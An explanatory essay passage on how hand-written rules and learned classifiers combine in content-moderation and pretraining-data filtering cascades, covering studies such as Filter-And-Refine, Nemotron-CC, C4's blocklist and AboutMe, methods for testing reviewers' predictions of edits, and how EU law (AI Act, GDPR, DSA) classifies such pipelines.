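Large platforms also use routers that are learned from the start. *Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage system that TikTok runs on its videos. A router picks out videos that may break the rules, and a ranker, a large model that processes both images and text, decides whether they do. The router compares each new video with a bank of known high-risk examples, called seed videos, and passes it to the ranker if it is similar enough. A clustering algorithm selects some of the seeds, and human annotators select others.

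This routing decision is partly a person's choice and partly learned. A reviewer with access to the bank could watch the seed videos and object to one. But the system measures similarity by comparing lists of numbers that a model computes from the videos, so the reviewer couldn't tell which uploads a given seed would catch.

The router stopped 97.5% of the traffic, leaving 2.5% for the ranker. In live experiments on 12 kinds of violation, automatic actions rose by an average of 41.27%, and precision across the system improved by 19.16%. Wang and colleagues also tested the ranker on 50,000 videos labelled by annotators. Its best F1 was 61.29%, compared with 36.81% for a conventional classifier.

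All 50,000 test videos came from the router's output, so the F1 figures leave out violations in videos that the router didn't pass to the ranker. On a platform with 100 million uploads a day, the router wouldn't pass on 97.5 million of them. If one in 10,000 of those broke the rules, the system would miss 9,750 violations a day, and none of these would affect the ranker's F1. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the router could cause the system to miss violations, but they don't estimate how many. A team could do so by sending annotators a random sample of the videos that the router didn't pass on.

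### Moving a threshold from 0.95 to 0.99

Minko and colleagues combined a moderation model of 147 million parameters with one of 8 billion and tested the cascade on PolyGuard, a multilingual benchmark of prompts to chatbots and the chatbots' responses. The small model labels everything first. If its confidence is below the threshold, the router sends the item to the large model. They measured what happened both to the items that stayed with the small model and to those sent on.

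| Version | Prompts escalated | F1 on prompts | Responses escalated | F1 on responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 0% | 66.2% | 0% | 49.1% |
| Threshold 0.95 | 43% | 77.4% | 35% | 65.0% |
| Threshold 0.99 | 62% | 81.1% | 58% | 70.2% |
| Large model alone | 100% | 85.8% | 100% | 79.2% |

Raising the confidence threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 sent another 19% of all prompts and 23% of all responses to the large model, because the small model's confidence was often between the two values. Someone reading the change in the code would probably think it minor. The shares could be quite different on other data.

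The small model's confidence is useful for deciding what to escalate. Escalating 43% of the prompts at random would have given an F1 of roughly 75%, about 43% of the way from the small model's score to the large model's. The cascade reached 77.4%. For responses, escalating 35% at random would have given about 60%, while the cascade reached 65.0%. These estimates are rough because F1 doesn't average exactly. Minko and colleagues leave a fuller analysis of calibration to future work, so a confidence of 0.99 may not mean that the small model is right 99% of the time.

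The higher threshold may save no time over running the large model alone. In a separate speed test with one request at a time, the small model took 0.020 seconds and the large one 0.051. A cascade that escalates 62% of prompts would therefore average 0.020 + 0.62 × 0.051 = 0.052 seconds, slightly more than the large model alone. With the threshold at 0.95, the average is 0.042 seconds. Processing many requests together would change these times, perhaps in the small model's favour.

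Changing the threshold does not affect how much of this cascade a reviewer can predict. Both stages are learned, so the reviewer cannot rule out any outcome at 0.95, 0.99 or any other value.

### When a learned score switches the rules off

In the cascades above, a model decides what happens to the items that remain after the rules are applied. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) reversed this relationship. The team, at NVIDIA, built an English corpus from Common Crawl and began with a standard set of filters, including the hand-written rules from C4 and those of Rae and colleagues. On 13 snapshots, the filters reduced the amount of text that a classifier rated as high quality from 127 billion tokens to 104 billion, a loss of 18.1%.

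They therefore stopped applying the filters to text that classifiers rate as high quality. To test the change, they trained 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each. MMLU, the first benchmark in the table, is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects.

| Text that the filters apply to | MMLU | Average of the other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| All text | 54.1 | 60.9 |
| No text | 55.5 | 60.3 |
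| All except high-quality text | 57.5 | 60.6 |

Exempting high-quality text gave the best MMLU score, but scores on the other benchmarks were slightly better with all the filters on. Each version had only one model, so differences this small may be chance. The stronger argument for the exemption is that it keeps more good text, which was the team's main aim.

Because the exemption depends on a quality score, a reviewer can work out that a 45-word glossary entry fails the rule against documents with fewer than 50 words, but not whether the pipeline applies the rule to it. "We removed this page because it had 45 words" would be true but incomplete, since the pipeline might have kept another page of the same length.

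In an ordinary web pipeline, the hand-written rules can at least remove a page on their own. With the exemption, removal also depends on the page's score, because a high score can save a page that the rules would have removed. This happens even though nobody has edited a rule. The filters also included a learned stage from the beginning, a small language model that measures how closely a page resembles Wikipedia and books.

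The choice of classifier strongly affects which pages are exempt. Su and colleagues compared the classifier behind FineWeb-Edu with another widely used one on a single snapshot. The two classifiers agreed on only 10.1% of the 11.4 million documents that at least one rated as high quality. If a team used one to grant exemptions and then switched to the other, most of the exempt pages would be different.

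In the final pipeline, a page's score also depends on the rest of the crawl. The pipeline ranks all pages by each of three classifiers' scores, divides each ranking into 20 groups of about equal size, and assigns each page the highest group it reaches in any ranking. A page could therefore move to a lower group because higher-scoring pages joined the collection, even if the page and the classifiers stayed the same.

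Su and colleagues say their general aim is to move from fixed, hand-written filters to learned ones that improve as models improve. A pipeline that follows this path may keep all the rules a reviewer can read, while those rules determine fewer and fewer outcomes.

### When routing makes no difference

A routing decision is harmless for an item if every branch would give that item the same outcome. It then doesn't matter whether the router uses a word count, a learned score or the time of day. This is true of the earlier 30-word page, which the pipeline removes whatever the language filter returns.

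Load balancing is usually harmless too. Elbakoury and colleagues contrast model routing with load balancing, which spreads requests over largely interchangeable copies of the same server. If the copies run the same model with the same settings, a reviewer can ignore which one handles a request. The reviewer should check that they do, since one server may still have last month's blocklist. GLiNER2's speed tests show that the runtime matters as well, because a request that succeeds on one copy may time out on another.

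Routing can do harm even when the models are equally accurate. If two models are each right on 90% of comments but make their mistakes on different ones, the choice between them could affect up to a fifth of the verdicts. For example, Su and colleagues compared two quality classifiers that agreed on few documents, yet language models trained on the documents each one selected averaged 59.0 and 58.4 on nine benchmarks. The choice of classifier made little difference to the finished model, but it could determine whether a particular owner's website was in the training data.

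Averages can also hide harm to a small group. Elbakoury and colleagues describe an expensive model that is always right and a cheap one that is right 99% of the time, with all its errors on one type of question about drug interactions. Sending every question to the cheap model would meet a 99% accuracy target but fail everyone who asks that type of question.

If all the branches are readable, a reviewer can show that routing is harmless for an item by working out each branch's result. If a branch contains a learned stage, this works only when the code ignores the stage's output or a later rule overrides it. Otherwise the team has to run items through every branch and compare the outcomes, which shows whether routing was harmless for the items tested but can't guarantee it for new ones.

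## Testing whether a reviewer can predict the effect of a change

Reviewers often look at a cascade because someone wants to change it. When a colleague proposes editing one rule, the reviewer has to predict which items will come out differently. This can be hard if a learned stage runs after the rule, even when the rule itself is readable.

Suppose a team edits the toxicity cascade so that it keeps comments of fewer than five words, instead of fewer than three. "You people are vermin" has four words, so the reviewer knows the new version will keep it. Whether the edit changes the outcome depends on the model's score, which determined the old outcome. With a score of 0.71, the old version would have sent the comment to a human reviewer, but with 0.15 it would have kept it. If the team later undoes the edit, the reviewer will know the outcome before the reversal but not after it.

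The reviewer can still say which comments the edit might affect. They are the comments with three or four words, none of which is on the blocklist, and this set is the edit's reach. All other comments keep their outcomes if the model stays the same and the cascade treats each comment separately.

### Edits that reach further than the rule

In many cascades, one of those conditions fails or the rule changes the model's input text. The personal-data cascade, for example, masks Social Security numbers before the document reaches the name model. If the team changes the mask from "XXX" to "[NUMBER]", the model may score the surrounding names differently, even though the edit has nothing to do with names.

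When a pipeline keeps a fixed share of pages, whether it keeps one page depends on the others. Suppose a classifier scores 1,000 pages and the pipeline keeps the top 10%, or 100 pages. The team then adds a rule that removes short pages before the classifier runs, and this removes 200 pages that had low scores. The pipeline now keeps the top 10% of 800, or 80 pages. It drops 20 long pages that it used to keep, even though the new rule doesn't apply to them and their scores haven't changed.

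Retraining extends the reach again. Many quality classifiers learn to distinguish a small set of good text from the crawl that they will later filter, so a rule that changes the crawl also changes the training examples. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, give the score that an ideal classifier of this kind would assign to a page *x*:

score(*x*) = *p*_good(*x*) / (*p*_good(*x*) + *p*_crawl(*x*))

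The two quantities measure how likely the page is in the good set and in the crawl. With invented values of 4 and 8, the page scores 0.33. If a new rule removes many similar pages, the second value might fall to 4, and the retrained classifier would give the page 0.50. The same could happen in *Deep Ignorance*, where the classifier's training data included pages that the blocklist had escalated.

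### Entanglement, and which component to blame

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, calls this problem entanglement and sums it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If a model combines many input signals and the values of one shift, retraining may change the weights of all the others. The paper applies the same principle to learning settings, sampling methods and data selection, which is the task of a filtering rule.

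They also explain how correcting an input signal can do damage. If the signal has been badly calibrated for a long time, the model that uses it has probably adapted to the error, so quietly fixing the signal can make the model's output worse. They argue from experience with production systems and report no experiment. Taken literally, their slogan is also too strong for a cascade in which the model is fixed and each item is processed separately, because a reviewer can then work out how far the effects of an edit extend.

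FLUX, the web-filtering pipeline by Gowtham and colleagues, contains a small example of entanglement. An earlier pipeline had used a single quality classifier with a threshold of 0.018112. The team added a second classifier and accepted pages that passed either one. With the old threshold, the new pipeline kept plenty of text, but models trained on that text were weaker, so the team raised the threshold to 0.025119. A reviewer who read only the line containing the old threshold could not have known that adding a classifier elsewhere would make it a poor choice.

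When a system with several models makes a mistake, it can be hard to tell which one to fix. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, studied a system that captions photographs. A detector lists words for what is in the picture, a language model turns the words into candidate captions without seeing the picture, and a reranker picks the best match. One caption mentioned a blender that wasn't there. The detector had given "blender" a score of only 0.57, the language model had put the word into an implausible sentence, and the reranker had chosen that sentence.

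The researchers paid people online to correct each component's output by hand. They fed the corrections back into the system, let it finish the caption and had people rate the result. Of the original captions for 1,000 photographs, 57.8% were satisfactory. Correcting the detector brought an improvement of 18%, correcting the language model 3% and correcting the reranker 27%. The system's designers had assumed that the detector was the better component to improve.

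Some corrections made the caption worse. In a picture of a teddy bear with glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. After this error was corrected, the language model assigned a low probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses and produced a caption about a person.

Retraining the later models doesn't always prevent such damage. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this in a system that detects cars and pedestrians from stereo images, which are pairs of pictures taken from slightly different positions. Improving one model in the system could make the models after it worse, even after retraining. In a filtering pipeline, improving the language filter could likewise make the quality classifier after it work less well.

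### What C4's word list removed

A word list contains no model, and a reviewer can predict its result for every page. The same reviewer can still be badly wrong about how the list will affect a whole collection.

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version they built without the blocklist of obscenities. The list reduced the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion, so it removed under 8% of documents but 21% of tokens. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the others about 430. A single listed word is enough to remove a page, and longer pages have more chances to contain one. A reviewer might have predicted that the list would remove longer pages, but could hardly have predicted how much longer they would be.

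Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary to see what they were about. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law or politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than those that mentioned a race or ethnicity. The researchers read a sample of the removed pages and found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were not offensive or not sexual.

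They also estimated which variety of English each page was written in:

| Variety of English | Share of pages that the list removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

These labels come from a model that other researchers trained on tweets and US census data, so they may be less reliable for web pages. They describe the language of a page, not the identity of its author. Even so, the gap between 42% and 6.2% is large, and it cannot be seen in the overall rate of under 8%.

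Part of the result comes from the list's original purpose, which was to keep certain words out of a search engine's automatic suggestions. Blocking a suggestion by mistake does a user little harm, whereas the same match in C4 deletes a whole page. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists to filter web corpora. However, a team that wants to keep its list can at least delete single words and know which pages will return.

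### Nineteen rules that nobody aimed at fashion

Rules about the form of a text can have even more surprising effects, because they don't mention any subject. For *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million websites on which the owners describe themselves. From these descriptions they extracted each site's topic, its location and, for individuals, roles such as "teacher" or "jewelry designer". They then took another page at random from each site and ran ten filters on it. One filter was a set of 19 hand-written rules by Rae and colleagues about features such as length, repetition and symbols. The other nine were learned, five to assess quality and four to identify English.

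The hand-written rules removed very different shares of pages:

| Sites grouped by | Group with the lowest removal rate | Group with the highest removal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Law, 19% | Women's fashion, 47% |
| Owner's role | Counsellor, 16% | Jewelry designer, 42% |
| Region | Northern Europe, 26% | Eastern Asia, 31% |

When the researchers read pages from the topics that filters removed most, they found lists of product names and specifications. The original pages were probably mostly pictures. A shop's page can break rules about length and repetition without being bad.

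Lucy and colleagues are specialists who could read every rule, but they wrongly expected the filters to favour organisations, which can pay for editors, over individuals. The 19 rules removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals' pages. Afterwards the researchers could see that this happened because organisations' pages were shorter and more repetitive, with more strings that weren't words and fewer of the common words, such as "the" and "with", that the rules check for. The difference is small, and the prediction concerned all ten filters rather than the rules alone.

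The learned filters' effects were harder to predict, and harder to explain afterwards. Lucy and colleagues tested what would happen if each filter removed the lowest-scoring tenth of pages. A classifier trained to favor Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit removed 33% of the pages from home inspectors' sites. Two other filters used Wikipedia as their model of good text, one through a classifier and the other through a measure of how predictable the text is, but their rankings of the 50 topics had a correlation of only 0.38. The second filter's ranking was much closer to that of fastText's language identifier, with a correlation of 0.86. A reviewer who knew only that a filter favored text like Wikipedia's would have known little about which pages it would remove.

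One language identifier, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some of these pages mixed languages, and others were in English but full of foreign names. The removal rates of the learned filters aren't comparable with those of the rules, which used their own published cut-offs. Lucy and colleagues ran each filter separately, so their figures don't show what several filters run in sequence would remove.

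### The same content in a different style

A change of style can reverse a learned filter's decision. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) took 100,000 pages from FineWeb and instructed a language model to rewrite them in Wikipedia's style without changing the information. They scored both versions with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and two similar classifiers from NVIDIA.

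All three classifiers gave the rewritten pages higher scores. FineWeb-Edu's average rose the least, from 1.19 to 1.49 on a scale from 0 to 5. Some pages that had failed at the usual cut-off of 3 now passed. The paper's abstract gives their share as about 7% for FineWeb-Edu, but its detailed results give 6%, and over 7% for one of the NVIDIA classifiers. The rewriting model may have changed more than the style on some pages, and Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz call their numbers approximate.

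Such a rewrite could also change whether a page passes a hand-written rule, such as FineWeb's rule on closing punctuation, but a reviewer could predict that change. The effect on learned scores matters for cascades because many pipelines strip menus or join broken lines before they score a page. The experiment didn't cover these steps, which change the text far less than a full rewrite does, but a reviewer shouldn't assume that they leave the scores unchanged.

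The classifier may not be the only component at fault. Three people rated each of 100 pages using the instructions that FineWeb-Edu's developers had given to a language model, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than a language model's. This gap suggests that the classifier learned some of its leniency from generous ratings. The gap may be smaller on other pages, because the researchers had picked pages on which the rewriting changed the score most.

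Nait Saada and colleagues show that a stricter quality filter does not always select text more like its examples of good text, so a reviewer cannot safely predict even this effect. Under their formula, a page with the values 1 and 0.5 scores 0.67, twice as much as the earlier page with 4 and 8, although it is less typical of the good set. It scores higher because it is rare in the crawl.

They trained models of 350 million parameters on increasingly selective portions of a web corpus. Accuracy on a set of school science questions generally rose as the filter became stricter. The models' ability to predict text from the good set usually improved at first and then got worse. With two of the good sets, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the good text less well than a model trained on the unfiltered corpus. The filter seems to help mainly by removing bad pages, so a team that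 tightened it to imitate a favourite source could end up with a model that imitates that source less well.

### From the filtered data to the trained model

Knowing which pages a filter removes still doesn't tell a reviewer how a model trained on the rest will behave. The largest early test of this is Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, who trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters, a small size by later standards. For one series they removed pages from C4 according to a toxicity classifier called Perspective:

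| Pages removed | Data left | Average change in question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2 |
| Score above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7 |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2 |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0 |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7 |

Models trained on heavily filtered data produced less toxic text but were also worse at recognising toxic text, which is a drawback if a platform wants to use them for moderation. The models that recognised it best were trained on data filtered to remove the least toxic pages. Part of the loss in question answering may be due to the smaller amount of data.

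Quality filters made models more likely to produce toxic text, possibly because books scored high for quality and also contained a lot of profanity and sex. The effects on particular subjects were also hard to guess. Academic and biomedical texts had some of the lowest quality scores, yet a light quality filter improved models' answers most in those fields. Models got worse at answering questions about books, while books had some of the highest scores. Longpre and colleagues conclude that a filter's effects can't be predicted from the characteristics of the text.

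### The edit-and-compare test

A team can test how well its reviewers predict the effects of a change by asking them for a written prediction and then checking it. The following test is a proposal, not an established method. It adds the written prediction to an idea from Nushi and colleagues: changing one component, rerunning the whole system and comparing the results.

1. The team saves a sample of items and records the versions of the code, lists and models, along with any random seeds.
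2. It runs the current cascade twice on the sample. If some outcomes differ, timeouts or unsaved random draws are responsible, and the team should know how often this happens before it blames an edit.
3. Someone proposes an edit to one readable rule. For every item the reviewer writes "changes", "stays the same" or "can't tell", without running a model. The reviewer also estimates how many items will change and which groups the edit will affect most.
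4. The team runs the edited cascade. If it would retrain a classifier after such an edit in practice, it does so here too.
5. It compares the outcomes with the predictions.

If the pipeline removes duplicates or keeps a fixed share of pages, its decision about each page depends on other pages, so both versions have to process the whole collection. The reviewer still makes predictions only for the sample.

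Suppose the edit from three words to five could affect 100 of 1,000 sampled comments. The reviewer marks these "can't tell" and the other 900 "stays the same". In the run, 30 outcomes change, all among the 100. The reviewer was right about 90% of the comments and made no mistakes, but identified none of the 30 changes. The team should therefore report results for the changed items separately.

It can then look for the cause by giving the reviewer the saved scores for the 100 comments. If the reviewer can now name all 30 changes, the missing scores were the only obstacle. If the reviewer still misses some, they may have misread a rule, or the edit may have changed the scores. Running the edited rules on the saved scores distinguishes these two causes. Any difference between that run and the full run comes from the model's response to the edit.

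The estimates for groups deserve as much attention as the predictions for single items. A reviewer of C4's word list could have predicted the result for every page correctly and still missed that the list removed 42% of documents in African American English. Sculley and colleagues recommend tools that show the effect of a change on many slices of the data.

A reviewer who correctly predicts the effect of one edit may not do so for the next, so teams should test reviewers on the kinds of edits they really make. For instance, they could ask a reviewer to predict the effects of old edits from the repository without having seen the results. They should also test edits together if they plan to release them together. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly revises its own detector of faked medical images. In one round it adopted seven changes that were each safe on their own. Afterwards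 the detector recognised 94% of real images but only 72% of fakes, whereas before it had been better at recognising fakes. Ten more rounds didn't fix the problem.

### How many items to sample

Many edits change very few items, and a small sample may contain none of them. Suppose an edit changes one item in 10,000. In C4 before the word list, that would be 39,500 documents. For a 95% chance that a random sample of *n* items includes at least one change, the team needs

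(1 − 0.0001)^*n* ≤ 0.05

which gives an *n* of about 30,000. A single changed item says little about how well the reviewer predicts, so a useful random sample would have to be many times larger.

It is usually better to sample within the edit's reach, so that the reviewer spends time on items that might change. If the team adds a word to a blocklist, it can search the collection for pages that contain the word and draw a few hundred of them, without using a model. The team should also run a large random sample from outside the reach. The reviewer predicts that all of these items will stay the same, so a program can check the prediction, and any change means the edit reaches further than the reviewer thought.

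## How European law and platform reporting classify mixed pipelines

A team can classify its stages, measure what its rules decide and test its reviewers without learning which laws apply to its cascade. Three European Union laws have made it necessary to classify mixed pipelines, and each involves a different test. The AI Act test is whether a system infers how to produce its outputs. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) test is how strongly a decision about a person depends on an automated score. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to state whether they used automation to find a piece of content and whether they used it to decide what to do about that content.

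These tests determine who has which legal duties, not whether a reviewer can predict a verdict from the code. One of these laws can cover a cascade that is fully readable, and an opaque cascade can fall outside some of them.

### What counts as an AI system

The AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that, among other things, "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. A recital, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, excludes systems based on rules defined solely by people. In July 2025, the European Commission, the EU's executive, explained how it interprets the definition in its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system*, document C(2025) 5053. The guidelines are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) can interpret the Act authoritatively.

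The guidelines exclude basic data processing from the definition. Such a system follows fixed instructions from people, without learning, reasoning or modelling "at any stage of the system lifecycle" (paragraph 46). One example is a database query for all customers who bought a certain product last month. A single trained component seems to be enough to lose the exemption, which resembles the strict view that one learned stage makes a whole cascade opaque.

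The wording of paragraph 46 goes further than the strict view in one respect. The lifecycle includes building a system as well as using it, so the origin of a word list can matter, although the working test for readability ignores it. A filter that consisted only of the blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* would be readable throughout, but a language model wrote the list, so the developers couldn't safely call the filter basic data processing. They would then have to ask whether a filter that only looks up words infers anything.

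Other paragraphs exclude some systems that contain a trained model. Some weather simulations use a trained model to approximate clouds or turbulence and feed its estimates into an established physics model. The European Commission places these systems outside the definition (paragraph 43), even though the estimates presumably affect the forecast, because it treats the learned part as a way to run an established method faster. For the same reason, it excludes satellite systems that allocate bandwidth using machine-learning predictions of network traffic.

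A filtering pipeline could contain something similar, such as a trained model that predicts how busy each server will be and spreads comments over identical copies of a classifier. This model only saves time, and no verdict depends on it. A model whose score determines whether a comment stays up does a different job. The Commission's example of supervised learning is a spam filter trained on emails that people have labelled as spam or not, which it counts as an AI system. The toxicity cascade contains almost the same kind of classifier, so it is probably an AI system too, however many comments its blocklist settles. If the team removed that classifier, the remaining word list, word count and human reviewers would probably not count as an AI system.

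For filters like this one, the result is close to the strict view. But the Act doesn't classify systems by how hard they are to read. The guidelines count early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI because they draw conclusions from rules that doctors supplied, even though a competent and patient reader could trace each conclusion by hand. A chess program that searches through moves and rates positions with a hand-written formula is excluded as a "classical heuristic".

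The line between these two cases is unclear, and a later paragraph of the guidelines mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining what makes them different. The Commission also lists searching and matching among the operations through which a knowledge-based system can reason, and a blocklist stage does little besides search and match. An ordinary blocklist is surely closer to the database query than to the diagnostic system, but a moderation system that chains several hundred hand-written rules to reach a conclusion about a user would be much harder to classify.

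### Objections to the guidelines

In February 2025, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation, criticised an earlier version of the guidelines in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, pointing out that it contradicted the recital. Under the recital, a system's capacity to infer takes it beyond basic data processing by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling, but under the guidelines, some systems that improve mathematical optimisation can infer without going beyond basic data processing.

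The ICCL also rejected two of the Commission's reasons for leaving systems out. The first is that people have used a technique for many years, which the Commission treats as a possible sign of basic data processing. The second is that a basic statistical rule could perform as well as the system, even if the system technically uses machine learning. One of the Commission's examples is predicting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average.

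The most important objection for filters concerns logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. The guidelines mention it as an example of a traditional optimisation method in their paragraph on systems outside the definition. The ICCL reads that exclusion narrowly and argues that the definition still covers a system if an agency uses logistic regression in it to decide who is eligible for public benefits.

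The bag-of-words classifier that gave "you people are vermin" a score of 0.75 is a logistic regression. On the ICCL's reading, a platform that uses it to remove comments is using an AI system, though a developer who read only the sentence about regression could easily conclude the opposite. The ICCL's narrow reading is more convincing, because the Commission distinguishes between making a system compute faster and adjusting the model it uses to make decisions, and a toxicity classifier is a model that a platform uses to make decisions.

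The July 2025 text keeps the passages that the ICCL had quoted. The two paragraphs contradict each other if taken literally, because a weather simulation with a trained component has involved learning at some stage of its lifecycle. A team therefore shouldn't treat paragraph 46 as a complete test. According to the guidelines, each system's architecture and functionality need their own assessment (paragraph 61), and no exhaustive list is possible. The guidelines contain no example of a pipeline in which hand-written rules decide most items and a classifier decides the rest.

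The European Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to have no obligations under the EU AI Act, because the Act's requirements apply to certain uses, such as those it lists as high-risk. A team that is unsure whether its cascade infers, and so whether it counts as an AI system, should first check what the cascade is used for, since the team may have no obligations either way.

### When a score counts as the decision

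Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are for contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still contest the decision, give their own view and ask for a human to intervene.

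A pipeline can divide such a decision between two organisations. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells these scores to lenders. One lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held, it told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. SCHUFA added that it made no decisions, because its customers decided whom to accept.

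This is the same division as between a model that returns a score and a line of code that compares the score with a threshold, except that different companies run the two parts. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU held that the score was itself a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR because the lender drew strongly on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led a bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases".

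The CJEU supported this with an argument about circumvention. If the score were only a preparatory step and the bank's refusal the sole decision, the agency would escape the rules on automated decisions, although its calculation largely determined the result. The applicant could then demand an explanation only from the bank, which generally wouldn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

The judgment fits the earlier conclusion that writing down a threshold on a learned score doesn't make it a rule, but the reasons differ. A reviewer calls that routing decision opaque because nobody can predict the score from the code. The judges asked how much the score determined in practice, and their argument would also apply to a score that anyone could calculate on paper.

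The judges' measure also differs from the share of outcomes that rules settle. In the earlier set of 1,000 documents, the cascade that needed both flags removed 40 of the 50 documents that the classifier flagged, or 80%, although the rules settled 92% of all outcomes. A company with this design could truthfully say that rules settle nearly everything, but the 80% matters under the SCHUFA reasoning because it describes the cases in which the score counted against someone. The judges set no figure, so it is unclear whether 80% would be enough.

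Commenting on the case in *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Nathan Genicot points out that the same score could be a decision when one bank relies on it alone but not when another weighs it with other evidence. This is awkward for the credit agency, which has to inform people before it processes their data, when it may not know how its customers will use the score. Those customers may include landlords, employers and insurers as well as banks. Genicot suggests treating every credit agency score as a decision, and mentions a US law that requires agencies to disclose scores regardless of how they are later used.

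A company that sells toxicity scores to platforms could face the same difficulty. One platform might ban any account whose posts score above 0.95, while another shows the score to moderators who also read the posts and the account's history. By analogy with SCHUFA, the score might count as a decision for the first platform but not for the second, even though the model is the same. The analogy is limited because SCHUFA was about credit. A ban that costs someone their income probably affects them significantly, but removing one comment may not. Removing a web page from a training set is even less like a decision about a person.

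### What the company has to explain

If a score counts as a decision, the person it concerns has a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU explained what this means in a case where a mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had weighted certain data about her equally. The information it supplied suggested that her credit was very good, which didn't fit the refusal.

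An expert appointed by a Viennese court proposed that the company disclose the customer's data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor and the ranges within which people received the same value. The company would also supply a list of other scores calculated with the same rule over a year, so that she could check that this information was accurate.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that a customer refused a phone contract after an automated credit check had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is enough. People need this explanation because they can't effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it.

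The CJEU had in mind a customer who may never have seen code, whereas the working test assumes a competent reviewer. A platform that sent a user a 300-character regular expression would have disclosed a stage that a reviewer could read, but it would have explained almost nothing to the user. It would do better to write that it masked a number because the number had the format of a Social Security number.

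Conversely, an explanation can serve its legal purpose while leaving the model as opaque as before. A bank might explain in plain words which facts counted against an applicant, and she might understand well enough to correct a wrong address, even if nobody could have predicted her score from the model's parameters.

When the blocklist in the toxicity cascade removes a comment, the platform can easily explain why by naming the word. If the model returns 0.97, the platform can truthfully say that a model trained on labelled comments gave a score above its limit of 0.95, but this doesn't tell the user what to dispute. With a linear classifier, the platform could also list the words that raised the score most. With a transformer, it would need another method and would have to make sure that the reasons it gave had really affected the score.

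Secrecy is a separate obstacle. A company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret can't simply withhold it. The company must inform an authority or court, which then balances the interests, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). This process can deal with secrecy, but it doesn't make a neural network's parameters easier to understand.

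### Two fields for automation

The DSA is the only one of the three laws that has produced data on millions of individual decisions. It requires hosting services to give users a statement of reasons when they restrict content or accounts. Online platforms also send these statements to a public database that the Commission runs.

Each statement has two separate fields for automation. One records whether automated means detected the content, yes or no. The other records whether the decision was not automated, partially automated or fully automated. The sample statement in the European Commission's *API and Schema* combines "No" for detection with "partially" for the decision, which might happen if an outside organisation reported a video and software helped decide what to do about it.

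Separating the two is useful for cascades, because finding an item and settling its outcome are often the work of different stages. But the values don't distinguish a word list from a neural network. The toxicity cascade might produce these entries:

| How the comment came down | Automated detection | Automated decision | Could a reviewer predict it from the code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It contained a word on the blocklist | Yes | Fully | Yes |
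| The model scored it 0.95 or more | Yes | Fully | No |
| The model scored it in between and a moderator removed it | Yes | Not, or partially | No |
| A user reported it and a moderator removed it | No | Not | No |

The first two rows have identical entries, although the first removal is readable and the second is opaque. Human decisions appear as the least automated, even though no reviewer can predict them from the code. A high share of "fully automated" decisions therefore doesn't show how much of a platform's moderation is opaque. The database also has no entries for comments that the cascade keeps, so no one can use it to find out why harmful comments stayed up.

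### What platforms declared

*The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2025) analyses all 353.12 million statements that eight large social media platforms submitted to the database in its first 100 days, from September 2023 to January 2024, and compares them with the transparency reports those platforms published under the DSA.

| Platform | Automation declared in the database | Automation in the platform's own report |
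|---|---|---|
| Facebook | No fully automated decisions | 93.94% of removed content removed automatically |
| Instagram | No fully automated decisions | 98.44% of removed content removed automatically |
| TikTok | 95% of removals automatic | 45% of removals automatic |
| X | No automation at all | 36.5% of actions on content and 74.3% of actions on accounts automated |

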